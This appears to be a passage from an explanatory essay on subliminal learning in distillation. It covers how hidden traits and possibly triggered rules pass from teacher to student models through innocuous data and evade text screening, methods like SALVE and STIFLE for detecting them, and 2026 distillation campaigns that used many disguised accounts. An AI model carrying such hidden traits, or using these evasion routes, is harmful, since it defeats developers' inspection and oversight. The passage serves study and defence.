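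Identifying one favourite out of ten animals takes only 3.3 bits, far less than the teacher's answers can carry. Van der Weijden and colleagues restricted the teacher to single digits, which cuts the limit to 33.2 bits for ten numbers. They expected the trait to pass less well, but it passed better for almost every animal. They suspect that using fewer distinct numbers concentrates the signal. The restriction may also have failed to help because the lower limit is still far more than the trait needs.

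The trait is hard to see in any one answer because a model without it could have written the same sequence. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the sequences of a teacher model with a preference for pandas from those of a control. It scored 0.53, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A large set of continuations can still reveal the trait even if each continuation reveals very little. Suppose that loving owls raises the chance that a continuation begins with an even number from 50% to 51%. Someone who guesses from one continuation whether the teacher loves owls will be right 50.5% of the time. With 10,000 continuations, they would expect about 5,100 even starts from an owl-lover and 5,000 from a control, and would guess correctly about 84% of the time. A student's training can combine many such tendencies at once.

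How often each number appears seems to be part of the signal in some models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only the frequencies of its first numbers. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four larger OLMo models. The rest presumably depended on which numbers appeared together or in response to which prompts.

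In principle, a large enough set of answers identifies the hidden instruction itself. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, proved this by scoring each possible instruction s by how badly it predicts the teacher's answers. The average score is

L(s) = H + D(s)

H is the randomness of the teacher's own answers, which no instruction can remove. D(s) measures how far the probabilities under s are from the teacher's. It is never negative, and it is zero when s is the true instruction, so no other instruction can predict the answers better. Under mild conditions, every other instruction predicts them worse.

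Nobody can try every instruction, so Hu and colleagues built a search method called SALVE. They gave it 10,000 number sequences from a teacher that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls, along with the model that had written them. SALVE produced an instruction that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while several standard search methods never did. It also recovered traits from some sets of answers that hadn't affected a student, so a set can contain a trait even if one student trained on it seems normal.

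Inspecting the text is even less useful if the teacher doesn't write it. In a common form of distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probability of each possible next token. Tang and colleagues screened the students' text for any mention of bears, but a preference for bears still passed from teacher to student in 26 of the 30 pairs of different models they tried.

### Distillation by competitors

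Companies that distil a rival's model usually want its abilities rather than its preferences. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's exchanges concentrated on reasoning, while those of the other two companies were mostly about coding and the use of software tools.

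Other American companies had made similar complaints. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, and that Google has documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities.

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the accusation official in a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies estimated that these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. China rejected the claims the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026).

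People who accept that the distillation happened still disagree about how much it achieved. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (November 2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American limits on chip sales to China will achieve less than intended, because developers can draw on the abilities of models that others paid to train.

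The counts measure how much text the companies collected, but not how much that text improved their models. The clearest evidence would come from training the same model with and without Claude's answers, and only the accused companies could make that comparison.

People also disagree about whether the practice is wrong. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters notes that it isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese models. But those are open models, which their makers have released for others to use.

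The experiments with owls and numbers have little bearing on these campaigns. DeepSeek can't start from Claude's weights, so hidden traits should pass only weakly, if at all. A competitor learns from the content of the answers, as the taxi firm's rival did. Hidden traits are a greater risk for a company that distils its own models, since its teachers and students often start from the same weights.

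### Slowing down a distiller

A service can limit how many questions each account may ask, but Anthropic's figures suggest why this is hard to enforce. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which could pass for one busy programmer's use. With a limit of 100 per account, a campaign of that size would still have been possible, but it would have needed 160,000 accounts. As in the statistical database, a limit works only if askers who share their answers also share the limit, and a distiller will try to hide that the accounts belong together. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says that the agencies described how the companies disguised their requests.

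Showing customers only a summary of a model's reasoning should make its answers less useful for training, because a student model often needs to learn the steps. DeepSeek's apparent interest in reasoning is consistent with this. But the final answers remain available because paying customers need them. Nobody appears to have published a test of how much summaries or account limits slow down a distiller.

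The evidence for hiding token probabilities is better. When Chen and colleagues trained student models on the teacher's full token probabilities for a few hundred number sequences, the students recovered the teacher's trait almost exactly. Students trained on only the numbers recovered much less of it, even with tens of thousands of sequences.

Dubiński and colleagues also used probabilities for every result in their table except letter counting. When they trained the student on the text alone, it learned nothing about the random network except the format of its answers. It still learned the French rule, but only with 50 times as many sequences. The student shared the teacher's starting point in all these tests, so the benefit of hiding probabilities from a competitor could be different.

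Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that better detection will eventually hurt companies that depend on distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This seems plausible for future abilities, since a company that loses access can't copy the next model, but its existing models would keep what they have already learned.

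### Keeping unwanted traits out of a student

A developer who trains on another model's answers wants to gain the ability without the hidden traits. Removing every mention of a trait doesn't stop it from passing to the new model, as the number sequences show, and rewriting the answers may not stop it either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which traits passed through faithful paraphrases, and even through text that contradicted them.

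Choosing a student from a different model family weakens the effect, but developers often want the same family for other reasons. They can also constrain the training to keep the student from drifting towards the trait. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that such a constraint suppresses the transfer while preserving performance on the task.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) introduces STIFLE, a method that finds and blocks a hidden trait without the developer needing to know what to look for. Its tests used only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The method also assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks, and the paper leaves triggered traits to future work. STIFLE might therefore miss a rule such as answering in French only when a woman's name appears.
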